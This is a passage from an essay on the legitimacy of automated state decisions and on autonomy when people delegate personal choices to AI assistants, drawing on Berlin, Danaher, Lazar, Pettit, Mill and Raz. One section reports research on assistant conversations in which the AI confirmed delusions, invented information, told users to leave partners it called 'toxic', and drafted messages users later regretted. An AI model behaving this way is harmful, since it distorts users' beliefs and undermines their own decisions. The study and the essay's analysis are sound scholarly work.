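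"I'm so sorry for you" is partly a report of what the speaker feels, and the report is false if nobody is sorry. It is reasonable to value a true report more, so this preference need not be prejudice, even though the words came from the same source. A letter that cancels a debt is different, because the debt disappears whether or not the sender feels anything. These studies therefore support Coglianese's plan to have people do the listening more than they support having people make every decision.

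Neither set of experiments shows that anyone has a right to a human decision. A preference may rest on a mistake, such as underestimating a machine's accuracy, or it may be one that others have no duty to satisfy, such as wanting a judge of one's own religion. A right normally holds even when it burdens other people, so it needs a reason that those people ought to accept. A right can also exist where few people want to use it. Shany (2023) studied how new human rights have won acceptance and found that their supporters relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. Surveys can help show whether there is political support. They are also relevant to policy, because people may be less willing to obey courts they consider unfair, though researchers dispute how strong that effect is.

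### What the law grants

The best-known legal version of the right is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit or loan would usually qualify. Criminal courts and the police come under separate rules.

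The exceptions are wide. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases she can still ask for a person to intervene, give her point of view and contest the result. A government that passes a law to automate its benefits office may therefore have to provide only safeguards, not an initial decision by a person. The article also does not specify how thorough a human intervention must be. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that there is no guidance on how to judge its quality.

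The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the article by having an employee approve a program's result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

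In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court reached a partly similar result in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case about COMPAS. The court allowed judges to consider the risk score, but not as the determining factor in whether an offender could safely stay in the community.

The legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that Article 22 has failed in all its purposes, from making decisions accurate to protecting dignity. He wants the law to support human agency in ways other than putting a human in the loop. Legislators have been moving towards more automation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. Its draft also states that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision.

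Britain, which had kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including data about health. These limits would probably cover a program that read the letter about the 33 days in hospital, but not one that refused the claim by comparing two dates.

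## Whether people can be free under decisions they cannot follow

A right to human review of a decision protects one claimant at a time, but citizens as a whole may still not be free if programs decide much of what the state does to them and hardly anyone can follow how. Whether they are free depends partly on what freedom is. Isaiah Berlin thought that one popular idea of freedom had helped to excuse tyranny.

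### Coercion in the name of freedom

*Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969), the later text of a 1958 lecture, separates two senses of freedom. Negative freedom is the area in which a person can act without interference. Positive freedom is being one's own master, so it concerns who governs. People can have one without the other, since a tolerant despot may leave his subjects alone while a democracy regulates much of what its citizens do. A program that paid benefits on time and did not otherwise interfere with people could leave them with plenty of negative freedom, even if nobody had elected or understood it.

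Berlin worried that positive freedom could be used to justify coercion. A man who wants to be his own master may feel that his impulses get in the way, as when he drinks although he has resolved to stop. He comes to think of his reason as his real self and of the drinking as something that happens to him. Someone else can then claim to know better than he does what this real self wants. On that view, forcing him to obey only makes him do what he truly wills, so he is free even while he struggles.

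Berlin accepts that one person may know what is good for another, and that force is sometimes justified, for instance for the sake of public health. But he calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were wiser with what he actually chooses. Good predictions make this mistake more tempting. Suppose a ministry withholds part of a man's benefit to pay off his debts, because a model predicts that he will be glad of it in five years. Even if the model is right and the policy is good, he has not chosen it.

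### If the machine were right

The rulers in Berlin's account include inquisitors and dictators, who were often wrong and usually cruel. His warning might not seem to apply to a machine that knew the best policy, and Berlin concedes some of this. Where people agree on their ends, he writes, only technical questions remain, which "experts or machines" could settle. He also says that if the rationalists had been right about reason and society, their conclusion would perhaps follow, because a law that forbids only what no sane person could want restrains nobody.

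Berlin thinks they were wrong, because people's ends conflict and somebody has to choose between them. But even if he was mistaken and the machine had found the one correct plan, that could justify coercion but would not turn it into freedom, just as a perfectly fair tax is still compulsory.

People governed by an inscrutable machine would also be unfree by the rationalists' own standard. In their view, as Berlin describes it, a schoolboy who recites theorems on his teacher's authority is obeying an outside force, and he becomes free when he understands the proof and can no longer wish the answer were different. The German philosopher Fichte defended compulsory education by arguing that pupils would later recognise the reasons for it. Nobody can promise this about a machine whose reasons no human will ever grasp. Its subjects would remain like the schoolboy who hasn't understood the proof,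 however good the machine's answers were.

People may also accept a great deal of control from rulers they regard as their own. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin said that someone who cares about self-government may not mind how far the authorities pry into his life, as long as they are his representatives or his people. A machine does not become either of these by making correct decisions.

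### Rule by those who know best

The American philosopher David Estlund made a similar point about human experts, and John Danaher built his argument about algorithms on it. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), restates the case for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in four steps:

1. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and we should judge procedures by whether they reach the better ones.
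2. In any society, some people know more than others about which outcomes these are.
3. Procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Legitimacy is therefore more likely when authority belongs to an elite of the knowledgeable.

Someone who cares only about results will find this argument hard to resist. Estlund rejects its third step, because knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know what I should eat, but she has no right to lock my fridge. Estlund thinks a procedure can rightfully be used to coerce people only if its defenders can justify it to them in terms they can understand and could reasonably accept.

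Experts may be unable to meet this condition. Danaher points out that they may know more than they can explain, even to themselves. A group may also make good decisions because its members' knowledge happens to combine in a way none of them could describe. Citizens would then have to obey simply because the group had been right before.

### Danaher's argument from opacity

Danaher thinks that programs are even more likely than experts to fail in this way. He separates this worry from the more familiar one about companies and governments collecting data in secret. A ministry could get everyone's consent to use their data and publish its program in full without anybody being able to understand why the program refused a particular claim. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and comprehend them,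 and this reliance limits both.

Danaher's example is the way Amazon stocks some of its warehouses. People used to shelve books with books and toys with toys. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is space, so a novel may sit beside a frying pan. The system wastes less space and its purpose is easy to grasp, but workers could not find anything without the software to plan their route. Danaher fears that governments will adopt programs one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until citizens depend on them as these workers depend on Amazon's software.

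In Danaher's view, citizens must be able to criticise the factors behind the state's decisions if it is to treat them as equals, though they need not follow every detail. A claimant who knows only a program's general purpose, such as that it "identifies weak claims", knows too little to do this. She might know enough if she learned that it counts days of delay and days in hospital, and roughly how much weight it gives each, but Danaher doesn't say exactly how much she must know.

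He gives three reasons why engineers will struggle to build programs that people can follow. Companies and agencies have an interest in secrecy. Learned models develop their own rules, which may be too complicated to put into words. And each new program runs on top of others by different authors, so someone who understands one of them may not understand the combined system.

These difficulties are real, but opaque programs are not always the most accurate. The bail system that outperformed nine in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city was a simple points system, and Burgess predicted parole outcomes by counting 21 facts. A government could print either method in full on a sheet of paper. When a simple formula does nearly as well as a complicated one, a government that chooses the complicated one makes its decisions harder to understand for very little gain in accuracy.

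Juries are a problem for the first premise. They deliberate in private and usually give no reasons, yet most people in countries with juries consider their verdicts legitimate. Danaher could answer that jurors are citizens taking part, and that everyone can understand how a court selects them and what it asks them to decide. This is a good answer, but it means people can accept an opaque step in a procedure that is otherwise open to them, and a program might be such a step.

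### Why Danaher doubts both resistance and accommodation

The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged people to resist such systems by politicising and even sabotaging them. Danaher thinks this would be hard, because the technology is everywhere and people stop noticing it, and he doubts that it would be right. An understaffed tax agency may need software to find evasion that its staff would miss, and lost tax means worse public services. Programs might also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation protects minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and suggests that members of a privileged majority may dislike it because human officials tend to favour them. Danaher doesn't endorse this, since programmers can build in their own biases, but he thinks the possible gain in fairness counts against simply removing the programs.

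The other response is to keep the programs and help people follow them. The simplest way is to have a person review the results, but if nobody can follow the program, the reviewer can't either. If only specialists can follow it, citizens and courts will have to trust them, which replaces rule by algorithm with the rule by experts that Estlund rejected.

Danaher therefore considers ways to strengthen ordinary citizens. Drugs or implants might improve their minds, but raising everyone to the level of today's cleverest people would not let them follow a calculation with billions of parts. Citizens could record officials just as officials record them, but the extra data would not give them more understanding. They could also use their own AI assistants to explain what the state's programs are doing. He doubts this too, because governments and large firms hold most of the data and someone else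 would have to build the assistants. In the human–computer chess teams of the time, players did best when they mostly deferred to the computer, so people with assistants might end up following advice they didn't understand.

He concludes, rather gloomily, that the best hope may be a law limiting governments to programs that the ablest people can understand, along with some way of raising everyone else to that level.

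The idea of a personal assistant has become much less speculative since 2016. Anyone can now show a chatbot a refusal letter and ask whether the ministry should have counted the 33 days in hospital. The chatbot can answer by comparing the decision with the statute and the facts, without seeing inside the ministry's program. This makes it more useful for disputing a decision than Danaher expected, although it won't reveal why the program made a mistake. His worry about who builds the assistant still applies. The Emirati government will supply Mira, so a resident disputing an official decision would be relying on the government for help against itself.

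### Two replies about opacity

A common reply is that government is already opaque to most people. Few taxpayers could explain their country's tax code, and voters rely on experts to tell them whether a vaccine or a bridge is safe. Danaher agrees, but sees this as a compromise we should improve on if we can. He also fears that programs will widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

The reply also overlooks the difference between what most people don't understand and what nobody can understand. A citizen who can't read the tax code benefits from the accountants, journalists and opposition politicians who can. Most of Robodebt's victims didn't know how the government had calculated their debts, but the method was so simple that Peter Whiteford could see what was wrong with it in 2017. If a model with billions of parameters had calculated the debts, outsiders might still have noticed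 that too many were false by checking a sample against payslips, but they would have had more trouble identifying the cause. Understanding the method was not enough to stop the scheme promptly, though, and it continued until 2019.

Mikhail Volkov makes a more fundamental objection in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025). He argues that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of rulers' duties to the public and of the public's rights. Algorithmic decision-makers, however, do not seem to have these duties in the relevant sense, so philosophers' standards for human government apply to them with less force.

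A minister who cuts a benefit and refuses to say why wrongs the public, because she owes it an explanation. A program that cuts the benefit owes nobody an explanation, any more than a calendar does, so it cannot wrong the public by not giving one.

This is a sound objection to treating a program like a secretive minister. But in every case so far, a government chose to use the program, and a government keeps its duties when it delegates its work. If a minister may not withhold her reasons, she presumably may not arrange for decisions to be made in a way that no one can give reasons for. Volkov's reply would be stronger if a future system governed without any human institution behind it. Even then, he concludes only that the system's critics need new arguments, not that it would be legitimate.

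The philosopher Seth Lazar has worked out an argument that starts from the people who are subject to power and leaves aside the duties of whoever holds it.

### Lazar on power and the duty to explain

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. AI lets fewer people exercise more of it. An individual once had to go through legislatures and courts to influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions. The head of Northpointe could influence them by telling the company's engineers which definition of fairness to build into COMPAS.

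Lazar thinks power can protect the weak but always needs justifying, because it exposes people to wrongful interference, makes them unequal, and prevents them from jointly governing themselves. For their power to be justified, those who hold it need a good purpose and the right to decide, which for governments comes from democratic authorisation. They must also follow proper procedures, including letting people challenge their decisions.

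Suppose a town selects a hundred litter wardens at random, using a computer that notifies only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up a bottle you didn't drop. He is a warden but cannot prove it. Lazar argues that the town has failed to give the warden authority over you, because authority depends partly on people being able to know that someone has it.

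On this view, secrecy prevents a government from being legitimate, rather than just hiding whether it is, because people can't effectively authorise what they can't check. This partly answers Volkov, since a secretive government would still lack legitimacy even if the thing in charge had no duties to violate.

The resulting duty to explain is owed mainly to the whole political community. Lazar thinks that if a decision was right in substance, the person it affected will often have no valid complaint, but other citizens do have one if those in power acted without authority. Susienka thinks almost the reverse, that a correct decision by a machine can wrong the person it concerns. The woman with the late claim might want both a public explanation and an explanation of her own case. A published account of how the program treats hospital stays would satisfy much of Lazar's demand, but it wouldn't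 tell her whether the program had read her letter.

Lazar requires only that a reasonably competent citizen could find out whether officials are using power properly, not that every decision be explained to everyone. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), he would require governments to disclose a system's decision rules and show that its training data are suitable evidence, that it works robustly, and that it makes the right decisions for the right reasons. Coglianese does not require the last of these. A program that refused claims largely because of the claimant's postcode might pass Coglianese's test if it were more accurate than the clerks, but it would fail Lazar's.

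Automation may already be putting some governments' power beyond democratic oversight. Social Europe's *When Algorithms Undermine Democracy* (2025) cites Swedish cases as examples.

### Freedom as the absence of domination

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would say that Berlin overlooked a third kind of freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he describes a slave whose master is kind and never gives him an order. Nobody interferes with the slave, so he has a great deal of negative freedom, yet he depends on his master's goodwill and has good reason to keep him happy. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere at will, whether or not it does. Berlin's tolerant despot therefore dominates his subjects even if he leaves them alone. A state can also interfere with people without dominating them, as when it taxes them under laws they jointly control.

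Lazar rejects this idea of freedom. He thinks nobody can remove every possibility of domination, and prefers to measure freedom by the risk of wrongful interference. Suppose clerks wrongly stop 10 of every 1,000 benefits a year, and a program wrongly stops 3. By that measure, people are freer under the program. But suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that a hostile minister will change a setting so that the program wrongly stops 500, and that clerks would have refused to stop them. The expected number of wrongful stops under the program rises to about 8, still below the clerks' 10. If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected number is about 13, and people are freer under the clerks.

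Pettit would object to the minister's power even if the chance of abuse were one in a million, because she could change the setting whenever she liked and get away with it. If she needs parliament's consent and a court can reverse the change, she no longer has that power, so Pettit does not have to demand that abuse be impossible.

In automated government, the power belongs to whoever can change the program or switch it off, which may be a minister, a few senior officials or the company that supplies it. When clerks decide, a minister who wants more refusals needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some will object or leak the order to a newspaper. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on such resistance from its own officials. Coglianese counted it as an advantage that programs don't follow their own preferences,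 but this also means that a program will carry out an unlawful order unless someone has built it to refuse. Officials don't reliably resist either. Most Dutch officials applied the ruinous childcare rule, and Sandra Palmen's superiors didn't act on her warning.

It is less clear whether the program itself could dominate anyone. Pettit says that only an agent, such as a person or a company, can dominate, not a mere system. On this view, any domination through a program without a will comes from whoever controls it. An AI agent that plans its own steps towards a goal is harder to classify. If it could change how it treats people for purposes of its own, and nobody could stop it, Pettit's reasons for objecting to a master would seem to apply to it too.

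If legislators made a program that no one could ever alter, people would no longer be at a minister's mercy. Rousseau hoped for something like this when he held that laws, unlike human masters, could not be tyrants, but Berlin points out that laws can oppress people too. A cruel rule in the program would go on hurting people, and they would no longer govern themselves, because they would have lost the power to change it.

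Pettit's own remedy is to let people contest what the state does. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he suggests that citizens should be able to regard an unwelcome decision as bad luck rather than as the work of a hostile will. A program may pass this test more easily than an irritable clerk, because it feels no hostility. But a claimant who can't find out how the program works, or who last changed it, can't rule out that someone deliberately biased it against people like her.

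Individual appeals are not enough for this. If a program wrongly refuses 1,000 people for the same reason, and 50 of them appeal and win, the other 950 get nothing and next year's claimants face the same rule. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging while the government continued to use it. People therefore need to be able to contest the rule itself, and someone must be obliged to change it if they succeed. The public explanation that Lazar wants would help, because a journalist or a claimants' association could use it on behalf of the 950 who never appealed.

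Even that kind of control would not protect everyone. Berlin thought a free society also needs limits that no majority may cross, because an elected government can oppress a person as thoroughly as a king can. Voters who fully understood a benefits program and could change it at any time might still keep a setting that made life miserable for people they disliked.

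## What handing over personal choices does to autonomy

Autonomy means governing one's own life by aims and reasons one can endorse on reflection. Delegating personal choices to a machine may threaten it even when the delegation is voluntary. A benefits decision binds a claimant whether or not she agrees with it, but someone who asks a chatbot which job to take or whether to leave her husband chooses to ask and can ignore the answer. She therefore seems to remain free, yet she could gradually give up her autonomy by relying on the chatbot's answers because they are convenient.

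### Mill on choosing a plan of life

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life "has no need of any other faculty than the ape-like one of imitation". Mill argued that choosing for oneself requires a person to observe, foresee, gather materials for the decision, make it, and hold to it. He was attacking custom, which he thought was so strong in Victorian England that people no longer wanted anything unusual.

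Mill gives three reasons against following custom merely because it is custom. The experience behind it may be narrow, or people may have misread it. It may suit most people but not a particular person, since "customs are made for customary circumstances, and customary characters". And even when a custom suits someone, following it merely as custom does not develop their judgement, which, like a muscle, improves only with use.

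The first two objections apply only partly to a personal assistant, because it can draw on far more experience than any village and take account of one person's circumstances. The third is a prediction that people lose abilities they don't use, which evidence can test. It also proves less than Mill wanted, since a woman who lets an assistant run her finances may use her judgement on something she finds more interesting.

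Mill admits that a man might be guided along a good path without using any of these faculties, then asks what his "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He plainly expects the answer to be "low", but he has not argued for it, and a reader who judges lives by their happiness can disagree. Mill also imagines automatons that build houses, fight battles, try lawsuits and even say prayers, and says it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them. It would, but people can live in houses that automatons built without being replaced by automatons themselves.

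Mill thinks custom is evidence and has some claim to deference, so he does not want people to work everything out from scratch. He thinks an adult's task is to find out which parts of other people's experience apply to him. Someone who asks an assistant for advice and then considers whether it fits her is doing what Mill recommends.

### The Underground Man

The narrator of *Notes from Underground* (1864), by the Russian novelist Fyodor Dostoyevsky, makes a wilder case for choosing for oneself. Young (2012) reads the book mainly as a reply to Nikolai Chernyshevsky, a radical writer who believed in rational egoism. According to this theory, people always pursue what they think is in their own interest, so they would behave well if they understood what that interest really was. The chapter *Fyodor Dostoevsky and the Ungrateful Biped* describes the sort of reformers Dostoyevsky had in mind,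 who want to re-educate society for everyone's good and see people as utterly predictable.

The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* imagines that science has calculated every human action in advance and published the results like tables of logarithms. Life would be easy, and there would be nothing left to decide. He predicts that somebody would soon propose abandoning the whole system, just so people could live by their own foolish will again. He argues that reformers count wealth and peace among human advantages but omit choosing for oneself, which people will sacrifice all the others to keep.

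Dostoevsky's Underground Man is right that people sometimes knowingly harm themselves, which refutes the theory that they never do. He also shows that a calculation of someone's good is incomplete if it ignores her wish to decide. But the calculation could include that wish. An assistant that knew how much a woman valued choosing could show her three good flats instead of renting the best one for her. The Underground Man replies that no calculation can include this wish. He says that if tables of human behaviour predicted even man's rebellion against them, man "would purposely go mad" to get rid of reason and win the argument.

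He says he believes this but offers no proof. It is also a rather poor ideal of freedom, because a man who always does the opposite of what the table recommends is controlled by it as much as one who obeys it. If somebody tells him which of two options he will take, he can take the other, but a prediction kept from him may still be correct. A choice can also be predictable and still be one's own, as when a woman refuses a bribe and her friends knew she would.

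The claim that people everywhere prefer their own will to their advantage is exaggerated, since many people are glad to follow a satnav. Dostoyevsky has a miserable, spiteful character make the claim, and the man's defiance does him little good, so Dostoyevsky may not have agreed with it himself.

### Endorsing a decision to delegate

Mill and the Underground Man both assume that a choice is one's own only if one makes it oneself. Two American philosophers offered a different test. In a 1971 article on free will, Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts. Both want the drug, but one wishes the desire didn't move him, while the other is content with it. Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their desires, and that when the unwilling addict takes the drug, he acts on a desire he doesn't want to act on. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin develops a similar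 idea, describing autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them in light of one's deeper preferences and values.

On this account, delegation can express autonomy. A novelist who hates haggling may hire an agent to negotiate her contracts. She doesn't choose the terms, but she has decided that she would rather spend her days writing.

People can also bind their future selves. Dworkin uses the example of Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later orders to release him. When he struggled, they followed his earlier decision instead of what he wanted at that moment. This resembles the coercion that Berlin feared, in which someone overrules a person and claims to serve his real self. But Odysseus gave the instruction himself, so his crew did not have to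 guess what he had decided. An assistant that blocked a purchase because it inferred that the buyer would regret it would have no such instruction.

One difficulty is that the desires people use to judge their other desires may themselves come from others. A woman raised to obey may sincerely endorse obeying. Dworkin therefore required that the endorsement not result from manipulation or deception. He still accepted that an autonomous person could be a follower. A monk who has freely vowed obedience passes Dworkin's test, but Mill would probably say that the monk has let others choose his plan of life.

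### Raz on when to defer

A person can endorse an arrangement that serves her badly, so she also needs to know when deferring is justified. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how anyone could justify subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer has two main conditions, which *The Service Conception*, an article on his theory, sets out:

- She would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by trying to follow the authority than by not doing so. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
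- The matter is one in which it is better to conform to those reasons than to decide for oneself. This is the independence condition.

Raz wrote about authorities that give commands, such as governments, while an assistant usually gives advice. But someone who has decided to do whatever her assistant recommends treats its advice much like a command.

Suppose a woman makes the right decision in 6 cases out of 10 and her adviser would make it in 8. If she follows the advice only when she agrees with it, she does what she would have done anyway and is still right 6 times. To gain from the adviser, she must sometimes act against her own opinion. Raz therefore holds that an authority's directive replaces some of a person's own reasons rather than adding to them. Most of the bail judges who overruled the program would have done better to treat its recommendations this way. The woman can still reject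 an obvious blunder, such as the prediction in Meehl's example that a man with a broken leg will go to the cinema.

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that nobody can accept authority and remain morally autonomous, because an autonomous person must always decide for herself what she ought to do. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* argues that even if Raz's theory can answer Wolff, accepting authority still means giving up one aspect of autonomy for another. For instance, a patient who lets a doctor choose her treatment gives up some control over it but is more likely to live to carry out her other plans, which is usually a good exchange.

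### A pension and a marriage

Choosing a pension fund easily meets both of Raz's conditions. Suppose a 30-year-old woman saves £3,000 a year for 35 years, and her investments grow by 5 per cent a year before fees. She ends up with about £255,000 in a fund that charges 0.3 per cent a year, but about £200,000 in one that charges 1.5 per cent. She wants enough to live on when she is old, but she may not know how much a small difference in fees matters. An adviser who does know will help her get what she already wants.

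She loses almost nothing by not choosing the fund herself, because £255,000 is worth the same to her whoever chose the fund. If she objects to investing in tobacco, she can tell the adviser and leave the rest to them. But the first condition fails if the adviser earns a commission from the expensive fund, so she needs some evidence of whose interests the advice serves.

Suppose a man who has been married for twelve years asks an assistant whether to leave his wife. It tells him that 70 per cent of people in his position who separated were happier five years later. He should be wary of this figure, because the people who separated may have had worse marriages than those who stayed. But suppose the assistant could correct for this and predict his own happiness accurately.

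He would still have to decide whether happiness in five years is what matters most. He might think that he owes his wife another attempt, or that a promise made for life should survive some unhappy years. His decision also affects how good the marriage will be, since it will probably go better if he commits to it. His wife has a stake too, and she might reasonably not want a husband who stays only because the assistant's estimate was 45 per cent. Unlike the pension, a marriage can lose some of its value when someone else makes the decision.

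He can delegate parts of the problem without losing this. An assistant could explain what would happen to the house, or help him see that he has described the same quarrel six times. Deciding for oneself is also not always the most important thing in a marriage. If his wife were violent and he had come to think this normal, getting out safely would matter more than reaching the decision unaided.

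Raz's second condition doesn't settle which matters belong on which side, and people disagree about this. In many families, parents help to choose a husband or wife, and their children may endorse the custom on reflection. One rough test is whether the result would be worth less to the person if somebody else had chosen it. By that test, most people could delegate choosing a pension and some could delegate finding a spouse, but few could delegate the decision whether to stay married.

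### When delegation becomes a loss

Delegation is riskier when it is hard to reverse in practice. Odysseus arranged for his crew to untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens. A woman who is free to dismiss her assistant at any time may still find it very hard if only the assistant keeps track of her bills and commitments, or if she can no longer do the work herself. An irrevocable choice isn't always a loss, though. Someone who buys an annuity usually can't get the money back, and may want it that way, but she knows what she is giving up, while a person who slowly becomes dependent may never have decided to.

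A loss of autonomy is harder to notice when an adviser shapes the aims its client uses to judge its advice. Suppose an assistant earns a commission on restaurant bookings and recommends expensive places until its user comes to prefer them. She now sincerely endorses her taste. Parents and friends shape people's tastes too, so outside influence alone can't be the problem. The philosopher John Christman suggests asking whether she would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it. She would probably object to the commission, but not to a friend who had taught her to like jazz.

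People may also defer to an assistant on what to value. The woman with the pension can check her adviser's work against what she wants from retirement, but if she asks an assistant what she should want from life, she has much less to check the answer against. People also learn what matters from teachers, priests and novels, but they usually come to see the point for themselves and can later disagree. Someone who believes that loyalty matters more than honesty only because an assistant told her so is like Berlin's schoolboy reciting a theorem he doesn't understand.

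### A study of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such losses in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. On this definition, deferring to someone or losing a skill is not disempowering in itself. They give the example of a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS.

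A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a patient's visit to the doctor. The doctor controls her prescriptions and much of what she knows about her health, and so has the potential to disempower her, whether or not that happens.

One Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A second graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales:

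| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant supports questionable beliefs | It confirms delusions or supplies invented information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks it for moral verdicts, such as whether she is a good person | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

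Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe kinds, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Each of the other two occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind daily.

Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on health, and under 1 per cent of those on software. In some of the worst cases, the assistant called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users to leave them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Most of these users had asked for this help, and they seldom questioned what they got.

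A few conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, users had acted on the assistant's advice and showed signs, such as regret, that the action did not fit their values. Some had sent messages drafted by the assistant and later wrote that "it wasn't me". In 0.048 per cent, users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, and most expressed no regret. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message may not come back to tell the assistant.

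The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, particularly from about June. This was partly because people talked more about personal matters, but the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. The rise was gradual and roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models. Different users may also have been giving ratings, or people may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

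Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Companies train models on people's preferences, so training could reward an assistant for encouraging dependence. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often they were disempowering. High ratings may mean that people like flattery, but the researchers acknowledge that the ratings may also reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on advice and showed signs of regret.

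Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, list Anthropic as their affiliation. Anthropic's models graded the conversations, which outsiders can't read to check the grades, although the researchers published the instructions they gave the models. Over 95 per cent of the grades were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. The results aren't favourable to Anthropic, which makes a bias in its favour less likely but doesn't rule it out.

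Even with perfect grading, the study could not show how many people lost autonomy, because it examined each conversation separately. It could not follow anyone over time or find out what they would have done without Claude. Someone who often asks "what should I do" may ignore the answers. A man who finds it hard to write to his sister may send Claude's draft unchanged because it says exactly what he means. He would probably be graded much like a man who no longer knows what he means, though by Dworkin's test only the second man has lost any autonomy. Claude may also sometimes have been right that a partner was abusive. The researchers say that for people in acute crisis, safety should come before empowerment.

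### What people want to hand over

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, asking what they would give to an AI agent and what they would keep (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine parts of life, and said how much of each task an AI should do if it could do all of it. The researchers scored the answers from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

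People were most willing to delegate travel (an average of 2.40) and communication (2.37). They were least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support (1.51), where they wanted the AI to do nothing in 32 per cent of cases. Creative work (1.93) and physical health (1.95) were in between. Across all tasks, people wanted to hand over everything in 15 per cent of cases and nothing in 16 per cent.

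This order partly fits Raz's distinction, since few people care about booking their own flights. The high score for communication is more surprising, because some of Claude's users regretted sending messages it had drafted. But the communication category covered several tasks, and people who would let an agent handle routine messages may still want to write their own love letters.

Trust in the agent was the best predictor of how much people would delegate. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more delegation, while each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with only 0.08 points less. Delegation did not vary detectably with how much people thought a task affected their long-term well-being or identity. This is some evidence that people care more about how well the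 agent will do a task than about whether they should do it themselves. However, the analysis compared tasks within the same part of life, so it would not detect a general reluctance to delegate anything as personal as emotional support.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work but a person keeps control of the important decisions. They asked people who wanted the AI to do at least part of a task how it should do it. Of the usable answers, 66 per cent included requests for help or collaboration and 48 per cent included requests for the AI to carry out the task, with some including both. Only 9 per cent explicitly mentioned keeping the right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did. The other respondents may have taken that right for granted, but the survey doesn't show whether they did.

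The participants imagined agents rather than using them, and most already liked AI. People who had used AI for a task before wanted to delegate more of it, by about 0.16 points. They may have used AI because they disliked the task, or using it may have made them want more help.

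## What delegation does to skill, character and identity

People who have used AI for a task may want more help because they have become less able to manage without it. Such a loss hardly matters for booking flights, but it matters more for what Aristotle called practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and act accordingly. People need practical wisdom to run their own lives and to tell whether a machine is deciding well.

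### Learning to judge by judging

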